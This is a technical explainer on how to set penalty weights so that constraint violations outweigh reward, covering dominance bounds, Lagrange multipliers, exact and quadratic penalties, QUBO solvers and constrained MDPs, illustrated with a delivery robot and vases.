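# Choosing penalty weights so that constraint costs outweigh reward

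## What is a penalty weight, and when does a cost outweigh any reward?

A penalty weight is a number that fixes how heavily a broken rule counts against a finished task. Designers need one when a system chooses by maximising a single score and they want two things from it: the task done, and some limit respected along the way. The simplest way to put both into the score is a weighted sum:

U = r − λc

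The reward term r measures how well the system does the task. The cost term c measures how far or how often the system breaks the constraint, and it is zero as long as the system keeps it. The penalty weight λ is the number of units of reward that each unit of cost cancels.

A hard constraint rules out an option regardless of its reward, while a soft constraint only lowers the option's score. The weighted sum treats constraints as soft, because a large enough reward could in principle offset the penalty for any violation. But if the penalty weight λ is large enough relative to the available rewards, every violating option scores below every compliant one, so the effect is much like that of a hard constraint.

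Fixed weights are common in machine learning. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, put their popularity down to convenience: the designer gets one objective that ordinary training code can handle, at almost no extra computation per step. (The sum they criticise differs slightly from the one above. It adds the constraint function itself, so a system can go on gaining by over-complying, whereas c here stops at zero.)

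A standard example in AI safety, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), is a robot that moves a box across a room with a vase in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a negative reward for that, but the robot could damage many other things in the room, and listing them all may not be feasible. No choice of λ protects the things left off the list, because damaging them has a cost of zero, and any weight times zero is zero. Everything below assumes that c counts the violations that matter.

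### The dominance condition

Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of between 0 and 10 a day, incurs a cost of 1 for each vase it breaks, and has three ways to spend the day.

| Option | Earnings (r) | Vases broken (c) | U at λ = 5 | U at λ = 10 | U at λ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the careful route | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Take the short cut | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0 | −1 |

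At λ = 5, the short cut scores highest, even after the penalty for one broken vase. At λ = 10, the careful route scores highest. If roadworks close it, though, the short cut's reward of 10 equals its penalty, so the robot is indifferent between breaking a vase and staying idle, and its choice depends on how it resolves ties. At λ = 11, the short cut scores lower than staying at the depot.

The general argument has the same shape. Suppose r always lies between r_min and r_max, and every violation costs at least c_min. A violating outcome can score at most r_max − λc_min, which is top reward with the smallest possible violation. A compliant outcome scores at least r_min. So every compliant outcome beats every violating one if r_min > r_max − λc_min, which rearranges to

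λ > (r_max − r_min) / c_min

This is dominance: no available gain in reward can make up for the weighted cost of a violation. For the robot the threshold is (10 − 0)/1 = 10, and the tie at λ = 10 is why the inequality has to be strict. The comparison is between outcomes that are certain. (A one per cent chance of a breakage costs only 0.11 in expectation at λ = 11, so uncertain violations are another matter.)

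Much of the careful work on this inequality comes from quantum computing, because many quantum optimisers accept problems only as QUBO (quadratic unconstrained binary optimisation), a format with yes-or-no variables, a single objective and no constraints. Every constraint therefore has to become a penalty with a chosen weight. *A Quantum Constraint Generation Framework for Binary Linear Programs* (2025) gives the general form, in which the weight must exceed the largest ratio of reward gained to cost incurred over all pairs of a compliant and a violating solution. Checking all pairs is impractical, so the paper bounds the ratio by the largest possible numerator over the smallest possible denominator, which is the formula above.

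*How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020), a post on the Alignment Forum, derives the same inequality for AI agents. The agent maximises utility minus impact divided by a number R, so λ is 1/R. If some plan has zero impact, no catastrophic plan can be optimal while R is below the smallest impact of any catastrophe divided by the range of the utility function. Taking reciprocals gives λ > (r_max − r_min)/c_min. The post also gives the crossover between two plans: the one with more reward and more cost scores higher when λ is below the extra reward divided by the extra cost. For the short cut and the careful route, the crossover is (10 − 4)/1 = 6.

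### What the condition assumes

The guarantee holds only if reward has a maximum. If the robot's fees are unlimited, a weight of 11 fails when one breakage earns 12, and even a weight of a million fails when one earns more than a million. Donald Hobson raised this objection in the comments on TurnTrout's post, using the example of a plan with impact 10^50 and utility 10^1000. He did not want that plan to run, and concluded that a constraint is better than a scaling factor. The reply was that the post bounds utility between 0 and 1. That answers the objection mathematically, but whoever writes the reward term still has to make sure that the reward stays within the bound.

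The smallest possible cost of a violation, c_min, matters just as much. If c measures damage on a continuous scale instead of counting vases, a scratch might have a cost of 0.01, and at λ = 11 the robot will scratch a vase for any reward above 0.11. At λ = 1,100, it will do the same for a scratch a hundredth the size. If violations can be arbitrarily small, there is no positive c_min to divide by, and the formula gives no finite weight. (A finite weight may still work if the reward per unit of damage is bounded; the Lagrange multiplier measures that rate.) QUBO problems with whole-number constraints avoid this problem because any violation misses the target by at least 1. Alessandroni, Ramos-Calderer and colleagues (2023) use this in *Alleviating the quantum Big-M problem* to prove that a weight just above the range of the objective is enough.

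Recording only whether any violation occurred, with c = 1 if the robot broke something today and 0 if it didn't, makes c_min equal to 1, so dominance holds at λ = 11. But after the first breakage, further ones add no penalty. Suppose a visitor startles the robot at nine in the morning and it knocks over and breaks a vase. It can then drive carefully and earn 4, or drive through five more vases and earn 10. Under the yes-or-no cost, those days score 4 − 11 = −7 and 10 − 11 = −1, so the robot breaks the other five vases. If each vase counted, the days would score −7 and 10 − 66 = −56, and it would drive carefully.

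Economists call this the problem of marginal deterrence. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) observed that if the penalty for both minor assault and murder is death, it does nothing to discourage an assailant from going on to murder. Similarly, a thief who will lose his hand for taking five dollars faces no added penalty for taking five thousand.

Costs that saturate in this way turn up in current training systems, sometimes for good reasons. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, trained a language model to write small web applications and subtracted a penalty for each requirement that an application failed. They capped the total penalty just below 1 and computed the reward as 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − total penalty). The cap ensures that an application that runs always scores higher than one that crashes, which gets 0.1. But once the penalties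 reach the cap, further failures don't lower the reward. Because these failures are missing features, the reward only fails to distinguish bad applications from worse ones. If a safety cost were capped in the same way, the reward would give the model no reason to limit further damage once the cost reached the cap.

### Only the ratio of the scales matters

Suppose the robot's operator starts recording earnings in a currency worth a tenth as much, so a full day's pay is 100 instead of 10. If λ stays at 11, a full day's pay with nine broken vases scores 100 − 99 = 1, which is better than staying in the depot. The penalty is now a tenth of what it was relative to the reward, so restoring the old behaviour takes λ = 110.

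Multiplying r and c by the same positive number doesn't change any ranking, and neither does adding a constant to r. TurnTrout states both as formal results. The effect of λ depends on the scales of the two terms, and Ramirez and colleagues write that a coefficient "has no meaning on its own". A statement such as "we used a penalty of 100" is therefore nearly uninformative unless it also gives the range of the reward.

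In experiments, the weight needed depended on both the size of the cost and the reward available. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), an agent had to spread its visits across a map while staying out of holes. When the experimenters reduced the cost of a hole, they had to raise the weight to get similar results. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) found that simulated robots needed a larger weight, λ, to keep the constraint on tasks with a high attainable reward. On low-reward tasks, the same values often led to severely sub-optimal behaviour.

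Rescaling can also happen inside the training algorithm, where it is easier to miss. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular method for training language models, samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the designer combines reward and cost into r − λc before this step, both terms are divided by the same number and their ratio stays the same. But if the algorithm standardises reward and cost separately and then combines them, the effective weight on the raw cost becomes λ times the standard deviation of the rewards divided by that of the costs. In a group where earnings have a standard deviation of 1 and breakages a standard deviation of 2, a chosen weight of 11 acts like 5.5, which is below the robot's threshold of 10.

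Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, nevertheless recommend standardising separately when the system adjusts the weights during training. With a shared divisor, changing one weight also shifts the influence of the reward and of every other constraint. They acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original weighted objective. This is a serious caveat for a designer who worked out a fixed λ from the raw scales, because the dominance calculation no longer describes the objective in use.

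### Sufficient, and often far more than enough

The condition covers the worst case, where the violation with the highest reward is compared with the compliant choice with the lowest. Real choices rarely differ that much in reward. If the careful route is always open and always earns a reward of 4, then any λ above 6 keeps the robot off the short cut. A weight between 6 and 10 still ranks some violating days above some compliant ones, but the best compliant day ranks first, and the robot acts only on the top-ranked option.

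The range formula can require a much larger penalty weight than necessary. In the minimum vertex cover problem, the solver picks points in a network so that every link touches at least one chosen point, and it tries to keep the total weight of the chosen points low. *QROSS* (2021) notes that the penalty per uncovered link only has to exceed the weight of the heaviest point. Adding one point always covers an uncovered link, so leaving the link uncovered never saves more than that point's weight. With a thousand points of weight 1, any penalty above 1 is enough, but the range formula requires one above 1,000.

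Alessandroni and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient weight is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Intuitively, the smallest weight depends on how good the best compliant solution is, which is what the solver is meant to find. People therefore use upper bounds instead. *Resource-efficient formulations of the Knapsack problem for quantum computing* (2026) derives two for the problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit, one tighter than the other. *Towards an Automatic Framework for Solving Optimization Problems with Quantum Computers* (2024) also reports a rule of thumb, which is to set the weight at 75 to 150 per cent of the objective's range. The lower end of that range isn't guaranteed to be sufficient. For the robot it would give a weight of 7.5, and with the careful route closed, breaking a vase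 to earn a full day's reward would still come out ahead by 2.5.

An oversized weight would not affect an ideal maximiser, but it makes real ones perform worse. *A Tutorial on Formulating and Using QUBO Models* (2018) explains that a very large penalty overwhelms the original objective, making it hard for the solver to distinguish good solutions from mediocre ones. *Scalable Determination of Penalization Weights for Constrained Optimizations on Approximate Solvers* (2026) describes the same problem in solvers that find only approximate answers. Alessandroni and colleagues measured the effect on a trapped-ion quantum computer using ten small investment problems. The machine was more than ten times as likely to return the best portfolio with their tighter weight as with the standard recipe, which did about as well as picking compliant portfolios at random.

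*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* points out that a learning agent's reward grows during training, so a penalty weight that suits the trained agent may be far too large at the start. The paper considers it plausible that the agent would then focus only on the constraint early on and settle into a poor solution.

### Policies, discounting and budgets

So far the robot has chosen whole days. An agent that acts step by step follows a policy, a possibly random rule for picking an action in each situation. The usual model of its surroundings is a Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so with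 γ = 0.9, a fee of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29.

A constrained Markov decision process (MDP) adds a cost function and a budget. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays within the budget. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes a constrained MDP as a decision process with several reward functions, one to maximise and the others to restrict the policy. A budget of 0.1 vases a day permits one breakage every ten days on average. A budget of zero permits none, because costs are never negative and so cannot offset one another.

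*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes several ways to write the budget. One limits the expected number of visits to unsafe states, which is like counting broken vases. Another limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, which is like recording whether any vase broke. Without discounting, the probability cannot exceed the expected number, so a budget of 0.1 expected breakages also keeps the chance of any breakage to at most 10 per cent. But limiting the chance to 10 per cent does not keep the expected number to 0.1. A robot that breaks nothing on nine days and twenty vases on the tenth meets the 10 per cent limit while averaging two broken vases a day.

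A budget sets how much violation the designer will accept. A weight sets only the penalty for each violation, so the amount of violation that results depends on how much reward the agent can gain from it. Ramirez and colleagues think this makes weights poorly suited to requirements that are meant to be non-negotiable, because raising a budget is a visible change to the specification, while lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning. For example, cutting the robot's λ from 11 to 9 looks like an adjustment to a setting, but the robot then does better by breaking a vase on any day when that adds more than 9 to its reward.

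## How does a penalty weight differ from a Lagrange multiplier?

A penalty weight λ and a Lagrange multiplier λ* both multiply a constraint term that is subtracted from the reward, but the designer chooses λ, while λ* is a property of the problem. If the designer fixes a limit instead of a weight, λ* is the weight that would produce the same behaviour. It equals the rate at which the best achievable reward would rise if the designer loosened the constraint slightly. A penalty meant to outweigh every violation needs a weight greater than λ*.

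### The multiplier as a price

Suppose the delivery robot now chooses a speed x. Driving faster means more deliveries but also more dropped parcels, and its daily earnings are 10x − x². Without a speed limit, it would drive at 5 and earn 25. The city sets a limit of 3, and at that speed the robot earns 30 − 9 = 21.

At speed x, earnings rise at a rate of 10 − 2x, which is 4 at the limit, so λ* = 4. Raising the limit from 3 to 3.1 would increase earnings by 0.39, close to the multiplier's estimate of 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. Economists call the multiplier a shadow price because an operator should pay up to 4 per unit for a little extra speed allowance. If the limit were 6, the robot would still drive at 5 and the multiplier would be zero.

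The price can also replace the limit. Suppose the city drops the limit and charges the robot 4 for each unit of speed above 3, with a refund of 4 for each unit below. The robot then maximises

10x − x² − 4(x − 3)

and its best speed is exactly 3. An expression of this kind, the reward minus a price times the signed distance from the limit, is called a Lagrangian. The price has to be right. At a price of 2, the robot drives at 4. At a price of 6 it drives at 2, because the refund is worth more than the deliveries it gives up.

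One way to find the right multiplier is to work out the best total the robot can reach with each candidate. With multipliers of 0, 2, 4 and 6, the totals are 25, 22, 21 and 22. None is below 21, because the robot can always drive at 3, where the multiplier term is zero. Every multiplier therefore gives an upper bound on the reward the robot can get under the limit, and λ* is the multiplier that gives the lowest bound. Finding it is called the dual problem.

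Here the lowest bound equals the true optimum of 21. That happens whenever returns diminish (formally, the reward is concave and the costs are convex) and some option satisfies every constraint with room to spare. In other problems the lowest bound can stay above the true optimum, and the difference is called the duality gap.

### A penalty only has to be high enough

A penalty does not reward the robot for staying below the limit. If c = max(0, x − 3), the cost is zero at or below the limit and rises by 1 for each unit of speed above it. The robot then maximises 10x − x² − λ·max(0, x − 3).

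| Price or weight | Best speed with charge and refund | Best speed with penalty only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 |

Any penalty weight of 4 or more keeps the robot at the limit. Overestimating λ* is therefore harmless with a penalty, at least if the agent is an ideal maximiser, but does a lot of harm with a price. The penalty is also more robust when circumstances change. If demand grows and earnings become 12x − x², λ* rises to 6. A price of 4 then lets the robot drive at 4, while a penalty with a weight of 10 still holds it at 3.

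The dominance formula gives no finite weight here, because the excess can be arbitrarily small. A weight of 4 is still enough, because driving at a speed x above 3 earns 7 − x more per unit of excess than driving at 3, which is always less than 4.

A weight of 4 still falls short of dominance, though, because only the best compliant speed is guaranteed to outscore every violating one. The violating speed of 3.1 scores 20.99, while the compliant speed of 1 scores only 9. If a fault left the robot with just those two speeds, it would break the limit at any weight below (21.39 − 9)/0.1 = 123.9.

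### The exact-penalty theorem

A penalty is exact if some finite weight gives the same solution as the hard constraint. Wu and Braatz (2024), in *An Execution-time-certified QP Algorithm for ℓ1 penalty-based Soft-constrained MPC*, state a theorem on when this holds for problems with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and credit it to a textbook by Roger Fletcher. Suppose the hard-constrained problem has an optimal solution, and the penalty is λ times the sum of the violations. The penalised problem then has the same solution if λ is greater than the largest of the constraints' Lagrange multipliers.

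The inequality is strict to rule out ties. The robot complies at exactly λ = 4 only because its earnings rise more and more slowly as its speed increases. If they rose at a constant 4 per unit of speed up to a speed of 5, every speed from 3 to 5 would score the same at λ = 4.

In its general form, the theorem requires the weight to exceed the dual norm of the multipliers. This is a measure of their combined size, and it depends on how the penalty combines separate violations. Take two constraints with multipliers of 4 and 3:

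- If the penalty adds the violations together, λ must exceed the larger multiplier, 4.
- If the penalty is the square root of the sum of the squared violations, λ must exceed √(4² + 3²) = 5.
- If the penalty counts only the worse violation, λ must exceed 4 + 3 = 7, because the agent can break both constraints by the same amount and pay for one.

The theorem applies only when the constrained problem has a solution. If no option satisfies every constraint, the penalised agent settles on a compromise between reward and violation, and the weight determines which one.

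Diminishing returns matter too. Suppose a client offers 61 a day for a robot that drives at exactly 8. Loosening the limit from 3 to 3.1 would still gain only 0.39, so λ* is still 4. But driving at 8 earns 40 more than driving at 3, for 5 units of excess, so the penalty prevents it only if λ is above 8. The multiplier measures the gain per unit from a small violation. When returns don't diminish, a large violation can gain more per unit, so a penalty weight above the multiplier guarantees only that the compliant solution beats solutions close to it.

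Control engineers use exact penalties in model predictive control, where a controller plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every time step. A disturbance can push the system into a state from which no plan satisfies every constraint. A solver with hard constraints then returns nothing, leaving the controller without a command to apply. With soft constraints there is always a solution, and if the penalty is exact, the controller behaves as it would under hard constraints whenever they can all be satisfied. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000) discuss this use of the theorem in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*.

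Nobody knows λ* before solving the problem, and in a controller it changes with the state of the system. According to Wu and Braatz, Kerrigan and Maciejowski calculated a lower bound for the weight by solving a sequence of linear programs, which requires choosing a bounded set of states in advance. Wu and Braatz consider this complicated and suggest tuning the weight like the controller's other settings. Tuning may well produce a good controller, but it gives no guarantee for untested states.

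### Why the penalty needs a kink

Many designers square the violation instead, because a squared penalty is smooth, which suits gradient-based solvers. With the penalty μ(x − 3)² for speeds above 3, the robot's best speed is 3 + 2/(1 + μ), or about 3.18 at μ = 10 and 3.02 at μ = 100. The excess shrinks as μ grows but never reaches zero. In Wu and Braatz's terms, the quadratic penalty needs an infinite weight to recover the hard-constrained solution.

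At the speed limit of 3, earnings are still rising at a rate of 4, but the slope of the quadratic penalty μ(x − 3)² is zero for any μ. A tiny excess therefore incurs almost no penalty. At a speed of 3.01 with μ = 100, the robot gains about 0.04 in earnings and incurs a penalty of 0.01. The slope of the linear penalty jumps from 0 to λ at the limit, so even the smallest excess adds a penalty of λ per unit.

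Making the penalty severe far above the speed limit doesn't help keep the robot at the limit. At a speed of 5, the quadratic penalty with μ = 100 subtracts 400 from the reward and the linear penalty with λ = 4 subtracts 8, but only the linear penalty holds the robot at the limit.

This affects how a designer should define the cost term. If U = r − λc and c is the squared excess over the speed limit, no finite λ gives full compliance. A cost allowance of b would let the robot drive √b over the limit, so the extra speed per unit of allowance grows without bound as b approaches zero, and λ* is infinite at b = 0.

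A drawback of the kink is that the penalised objective has no well-defined slope there. Wu and Braatz avoid this by rewriting the problem in terms of the multipliers. The penalty weight λ then caps each constraint's multiplier, which can be anything from 0 to λ. In the robot example, a cap of 2 keeps the multiplier below the 4 it would otherwise reach, so the robot speeds. With a cap of 10, the multiplier settles at 4.

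### Adding a price to the quadratic penalty

The augmented Lagrangian method, which Magnus Hestenes and Michael Powell introduced in 1969, combines a quadratic penalty with an estimate of the multiplier. Write m for the estimate. The robot maximises

10x − x² − m(x − 3) − μ(x − 3)²

If m is 4, the best speed is exactly 3 for any μ. Otherwise, the method uses the remaining violation, x − 3, to correct m. After each round, it increases m by 2μ(x − 3), the slope of the quadratic penalty at the speed the robot chose.

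Take μ = 10 and start from m = 0. In the first round the robot drives at 3.18, and m rises to 3.64. In the second it drives at 3.017, and m rises to 3.97. In the third it drives at 3.0015. To get that close with the quadratic penalty alone, the designer would need μ = 1,330. (For one-sided limits, the method also keeps m from falling below zero.)

Completing the square also shows what the extra term does. Adding the multiplier term 4x to the penalty 10(x − 3)² gives 10(x − 2.8)² plus a constant. A quadratic penalty always lets the robot drift past its target, so the method sets the target 0.2 too low and the drift brings the robot to 3. Awai, Itoh and colleagues (2026) use this calculation to explain their experimental results in *Evaluating the solution performance of the augmented Lagrangian function on Ising machines*.

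### What oversized weights cost a real solver

Ising machines, some of them quantum, search for good solutions to QUBO problems, where every constraint has to be written as a penalty. Several papers from 2026 measure how much the choice of penalty weight matters.

Awai and colleagues tested three knapsack problems in which an item's value depends on what else is in the bag. They counted a one-second run as a success if it respected the weight limit and came within 5 per cent of the best value. On the 100-item problem they analysed in most detail, the quadratic penalty alone worked best with a weight of 40, applied to half the squared violation. With a multiplier term added, weights of 5 and 10 did better, and the expected time to a success fell to about a tenth. Both of these combinations in effect set the target load 20 units below the true capacity of 983. The comparison leaves out the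 effort of finding good settings, and three problems from one benchmark family are a narrow base for general conclusions.

Kužel, Koniorczyk and Povh (2026) ran a larger test in *Linear and Quadratic Penalties for Cardinality Constraints in Unconstrained Binary Optimization*. The task was to choose exactly k points of a network with as few links among them as possible. They derived weights that guarantee the correct optimum, either for a quadratic penalty alone or for a mix of linear and quadratic terms. They compared these with an augmented Lagrangian that starts with a small quadratic weight and adjusts from there. The table gives the percentage of problems that each combination of solver and method solved to optimality. The first two solvers ran on 225 problems, the others on 270.

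| Solver | Augmented Lagrangian | Guaranteed mix | Guaranteed quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum annealer with a classical clean-up step | 83.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Descent from random starting points | 92.4 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Simulated annealing (best setting) | 100 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Portfolio of classical heuristics | 100 | 97.4 | 94.4 |
| *Average quadratic weight* | *about 0.1* | *23 to 26* | *46 to 52* |

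The comparison favoured the guaranteed weights, because Kužel and colleagues computed them from the known optimum, which a real user wouldn't have, and took the smallest values that the guarantee allows. The augmented Lagrangian calls the solver several times, but even a hundred times as many simulated annealing samples raised the guaranteed mix only from 1.9 to 8.5 per cent. A simple greedy method with no penalties solved 17.8 per cent.

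The linear terms of the augmented Lagrangian and the guaranteed mix were about the same size on average, so the quadratic weight seems to have caused the problem. Kužel and colleagues explain that a solver that changes one variable at a time gets stuck in a compliant selection because, to swap one chosen point for another, it has to pass through a selection with one point too many or too few, where the penalty is μ. Simulated annealing accepts a worsening of size d with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a temperature that falls during the search. At T = 5, it would accept a worsening of 25 about once in 150 tries, and one of 50 about once in 22,000.

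Analogue hardware has a second problem, which is that it can represent coefficients only within a fixed range and to a limited precision. A large penalty therefore means scaling everything down until differences in the objective disappear. *Coefficient-Range Mitigation on an 8-Bit Coherent Ising Machine* (2026) describes the same effect. Eight bits give only 256 levels, so if a penalty coefficient is a thousand times larger than the differences between good and bad solutions, rounding removes most of those differences. In Kužel and colleagues' experiment, however, precision can't be the main cause of the failure, because ordinary descent on a classical computer failed in much the same way. The portfolio of heuristics shows that the damage also depends heavily on the solver.

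They also work out when a price can enforce the constraint without a quadratic term. Suppose a buyer must choose exactly three items, and the cheapest ways to choose two, three and four items cost 0, 1 and 3. A refund of 1.5 per item brings the totals to −3, −3.5 and −3, so three is the best choice. This works because the fourth item adds more cost than the third. If the costs are 0, 2 and 3, no refund works, because it would have to be at least 2 to make the third item worthwhile and at most 1 to make the fourth not. As the refund rises, the buyer goes straight from two items to four, so a quadratic penalty is needed to hold the number at three.

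### Budgets above zero

A cost budget can create the same kind of jump. Suppose an agent can choose a safe act, with r = 0 and c = 0, or a risky act, with r = 1 and c = 1. Its expected cost must not exceed 0.3. If it takes the risky act with probability p, its expected reward and expected cost are both p, so the best policy within the budget is to take the risky act 30 per cent of the time.

If a fixed weight λ replaces the budget, the expected utility is p − λp = p(1 − λ). For any λ below 1, the agent always takes the risky act, and its cost is more than three times the budget. For any λ above 1, it always takes the safe act and gives up the 0.3 of reward that the budget allowed. At λ = 1 every policy scores zero, so the 30 per cent policy is tied for best with all the others.

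The multiplier here is λ* = 1, since raising the budget from 0.3 to 0.4 would raise the best reward by 0.1. A designer who knows this value exactly and uses it as the penalty weight may still not get the right behaviour, even if the agent makes the choice repeatedly. An agent that chooses every day could meet the budget by taking the risky act on three days out of ten, but with a weight of 1 it has no reason to stop at three.

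In the speed example, the right weight picked out the right speed because each extra unit of speed added less reward than the one before. In a constrained Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, the curve of best reward against expected cost is instead made of straight segments. These segments connect deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation. A fixed weight either selects one of these policies or makes the agent indifferent along a whole segment. Most budgets fall between the expected costs of two such policies, so no fixed weight singles out a policy that uses exactly the budget.

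If the agent must pick one act for certain, the best reward within the budget is 0, but the lowest bound from the dual problem is 0.3, so the duality gap is 0.3. Allowing the agent to randomise between acts raises the best reward to 0.3 and closes the gap.

An exact penalty can still enforce the budget if it applies to the policy as a whole. The agent would maximise p − λ·max(0, p − 0.3), and any λ above 1 gives p = 0.3. But an ordinary reward function has to score each act as it happens, and this penalty can't be calculated from a single act because it starts only when the average cost passes 0.3.

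### Whether one reward function can express a constrained problem

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* rejects as "seriously flawed" the argument that the right multipliers can always convert costs into units of reward, leaving a single total for an ordinary agent to maximise. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy among its best ones. If merging the costs into the reward were enough, some deterministic policy would also be best under the constraint. But in problems like the 30 per cent example, every deterministic policy is worse than a mixture.

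The post's example has two states, left and right, and only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the right stays there and earns 1 under both a main reward and a constraint reward. An agent that starts on the left can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 under the main reward and −1 under the constraint reward. The expected constraint reward must not be negative. If the agent starts on the left 60 per cent of the time, the best policy stays there with probability 1/3. If it starts on the left 75 per cent of the time, the best policy stays there with probability 2/3. The best behaviour in the left state therefore depends on how often the agent starts in the right state, which never happens in an unconstrained problem.

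The post also compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy breaks even, including always playing rock. But an opponent who can adapt will exploit anything except the even mixture. Similarly, every policy does equally well against a weight fixed at λ*, but only the mixture that stays within the budget still does as well when the weight can change in response. Methods that adjust λ during training rely on this.

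Designers may not want the mixture anyway. According to the post, randomised decisions are hard to justify when people expect accountability and reproducible behaviour, as with self-driving cars. But deterministic policies can be much worse than the best mixture, and checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard. With randomised policies and a single discount factor, the check reduces to a set of linear inequalities, which can be solved efficiently.

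This bears on the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues think a simple yes or no won't settle the hypothesis, so in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* they aim to specify exactly what a goal must be like for it to be true.

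The 30 per cent example fails one such requirement. If a designer gives the safe act any score a and the risky act any score b, the mixture's expected score is 0.7a + 0.3b. This lies between a and b, so it can't be higher than both. But in the constrained problem the mixture is better than either act, because it earns more than always playing safe, and always taking the risk exceeds the budget. So no way of scoring the two acts would fix the failure, whether or not it uses a weighted sum.

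If the budget is zero, the agent must avoid the risky act altogether, and any λ above 1 achieves that. More generally, in a problem with finitely many states and actions where some policy incurs no cost, a large enough fixed weight makes the agent choose the best of the cost-free policies. A fixed reward can therefore encode a complete ban on an act, but in general it cannot encode a limit such as "at most 30 per cent of the time".

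*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) places constrained problems in a wider class, in which the goal is a convex function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. The paper shows that stationary rewards, which don't change over time, cannot express this class of goals. A weight that rises when the agent exceeds the constraint limit and falls when the agent stays below it makes the reward change over time, so the result doesn't rule out such a weight.

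## How large must the weight be when consequences unfold over many steps?

A large enough fixed weight can enforce a complete ban, but the size needed depends on how long the consequences take to arrive. The dominance formula covers a single choice whose reward and cost arrive at the same time. Over many steps, an agent can collect reward until it fails, and discounting shrinks the penalty if the failure comes late. Failure may also become unavoidable well before it happens.

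Suppose the delivery robot has a penalty weight of 11, which is more than a full day's reward of 10. If it skips its brake service and spends the time on deliveries, it earns 10 a day instead of 4, but on the thirtieth day the brakes fail and it breaks a vase. Without discounting, skipping the service gains 6 × 30 = 180 in extra reward and incurs a penalty of 11. If the brakes last 100 days and γ = 0.99 per day, discounting also reduces the penalty to 11 × 0.99^100, or about 4.

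One repair is to apply the dominance formula to totals instead of single steps. If the reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max, the discounted total lies between r_min/(1 − γ) and r_max/(1 − γ). If a violation follows within H steps, its cost of 1 counts for at least γ^H. The weight then has to exceed

(r_max − r_min) / ((1 − γ)γ^H)

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, that is about 111, whereas the one-step formula gives 1.

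### A bound from the time to failure

That calculation assumes the agent can keep receiving reward after it fails. When failure ends the task, a smaller weight is enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calculates how large the weight must be in this case.

Their example is a car approaching a pedestrian. If the car is too close and too fast, no sequence of actions can avoid a collision, even braking immediately. They call such a state irrecoverable, although the collision hasn't happened yet. The designer has to specify which states are violations, such as a collision, but doesn't have to know which states are irrecoverable, because that would require knowing how the car moves.

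They assume that an unsafe action leads to a violation within H steps. For the car, H is roughly the time it needs to stop. After a violation, the agent stays in the failed state for ever and receives −λ at every step. (They write C for this λ. In terms of U = r − λc, the reward is 0 and the cost is 1 at every step after the failure.)

The derivation compares the best case for an unsafe action with the worst case for a safe one:

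- An unsafe action earns at most r_max for H steps and then −λ for ever, a total of at most [r_max(1 − γ^H) − λγ^H]/(1 − γ).
- After a safe action, the agent can stay safe indefinitely, which earns at least r_min/(1 − γ).

The safe action is better if the second total is larger than the first. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

λ > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

With any such weight, an optimal policy takes a safe action whenever one exists. The table shows the numbers for γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1.

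| Steps until failure (H) | Most reward before failing | Share of the penalty left after discounting | Weight per step | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 90% | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 37% | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 0.66% | 151 | 15,120 |

The last column matters because most training code ends an episode when the agent fails and applies the penalty once. A penalty of λ at every step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of λ/(1 − γ), which here is 100λ. A designer who used the table's 0.11 as a one-off penalty would therefore set it too low by a factor of 100.

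The single penalty is the reward at stake (second column) divided by the discounted share of the penalty (third column). As the delay grows from 100 to 500 steps, the reward at stake rises by little more than half, but the discounted share falls by a factor of more than 50. So at long delays, nearly all of the increase in the single penalty comes from discounting.

(Thomas and colleagues state their assumption for steps counted from the irrecoverable state, while their proof counts from the action that leads into it. Read strictly, this allows one more step, so a careful user would put H + 1 into the formula. At H = 10 that raises the weight from 0.106 to 0.117.)

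Adding a constant to the reward doesn't affect a one-step choice, but it matters in this multi-step setting because an agent that fails stops receiving the constant. If the designer subtracts 1 from the reward at every step to account for time, rewards run from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. At H = 10, the single penalty then has to exceed 110.6 instead of 10.6. It has to be larger because an agent that loses 1 at every step can reduce its total loss by failing early.

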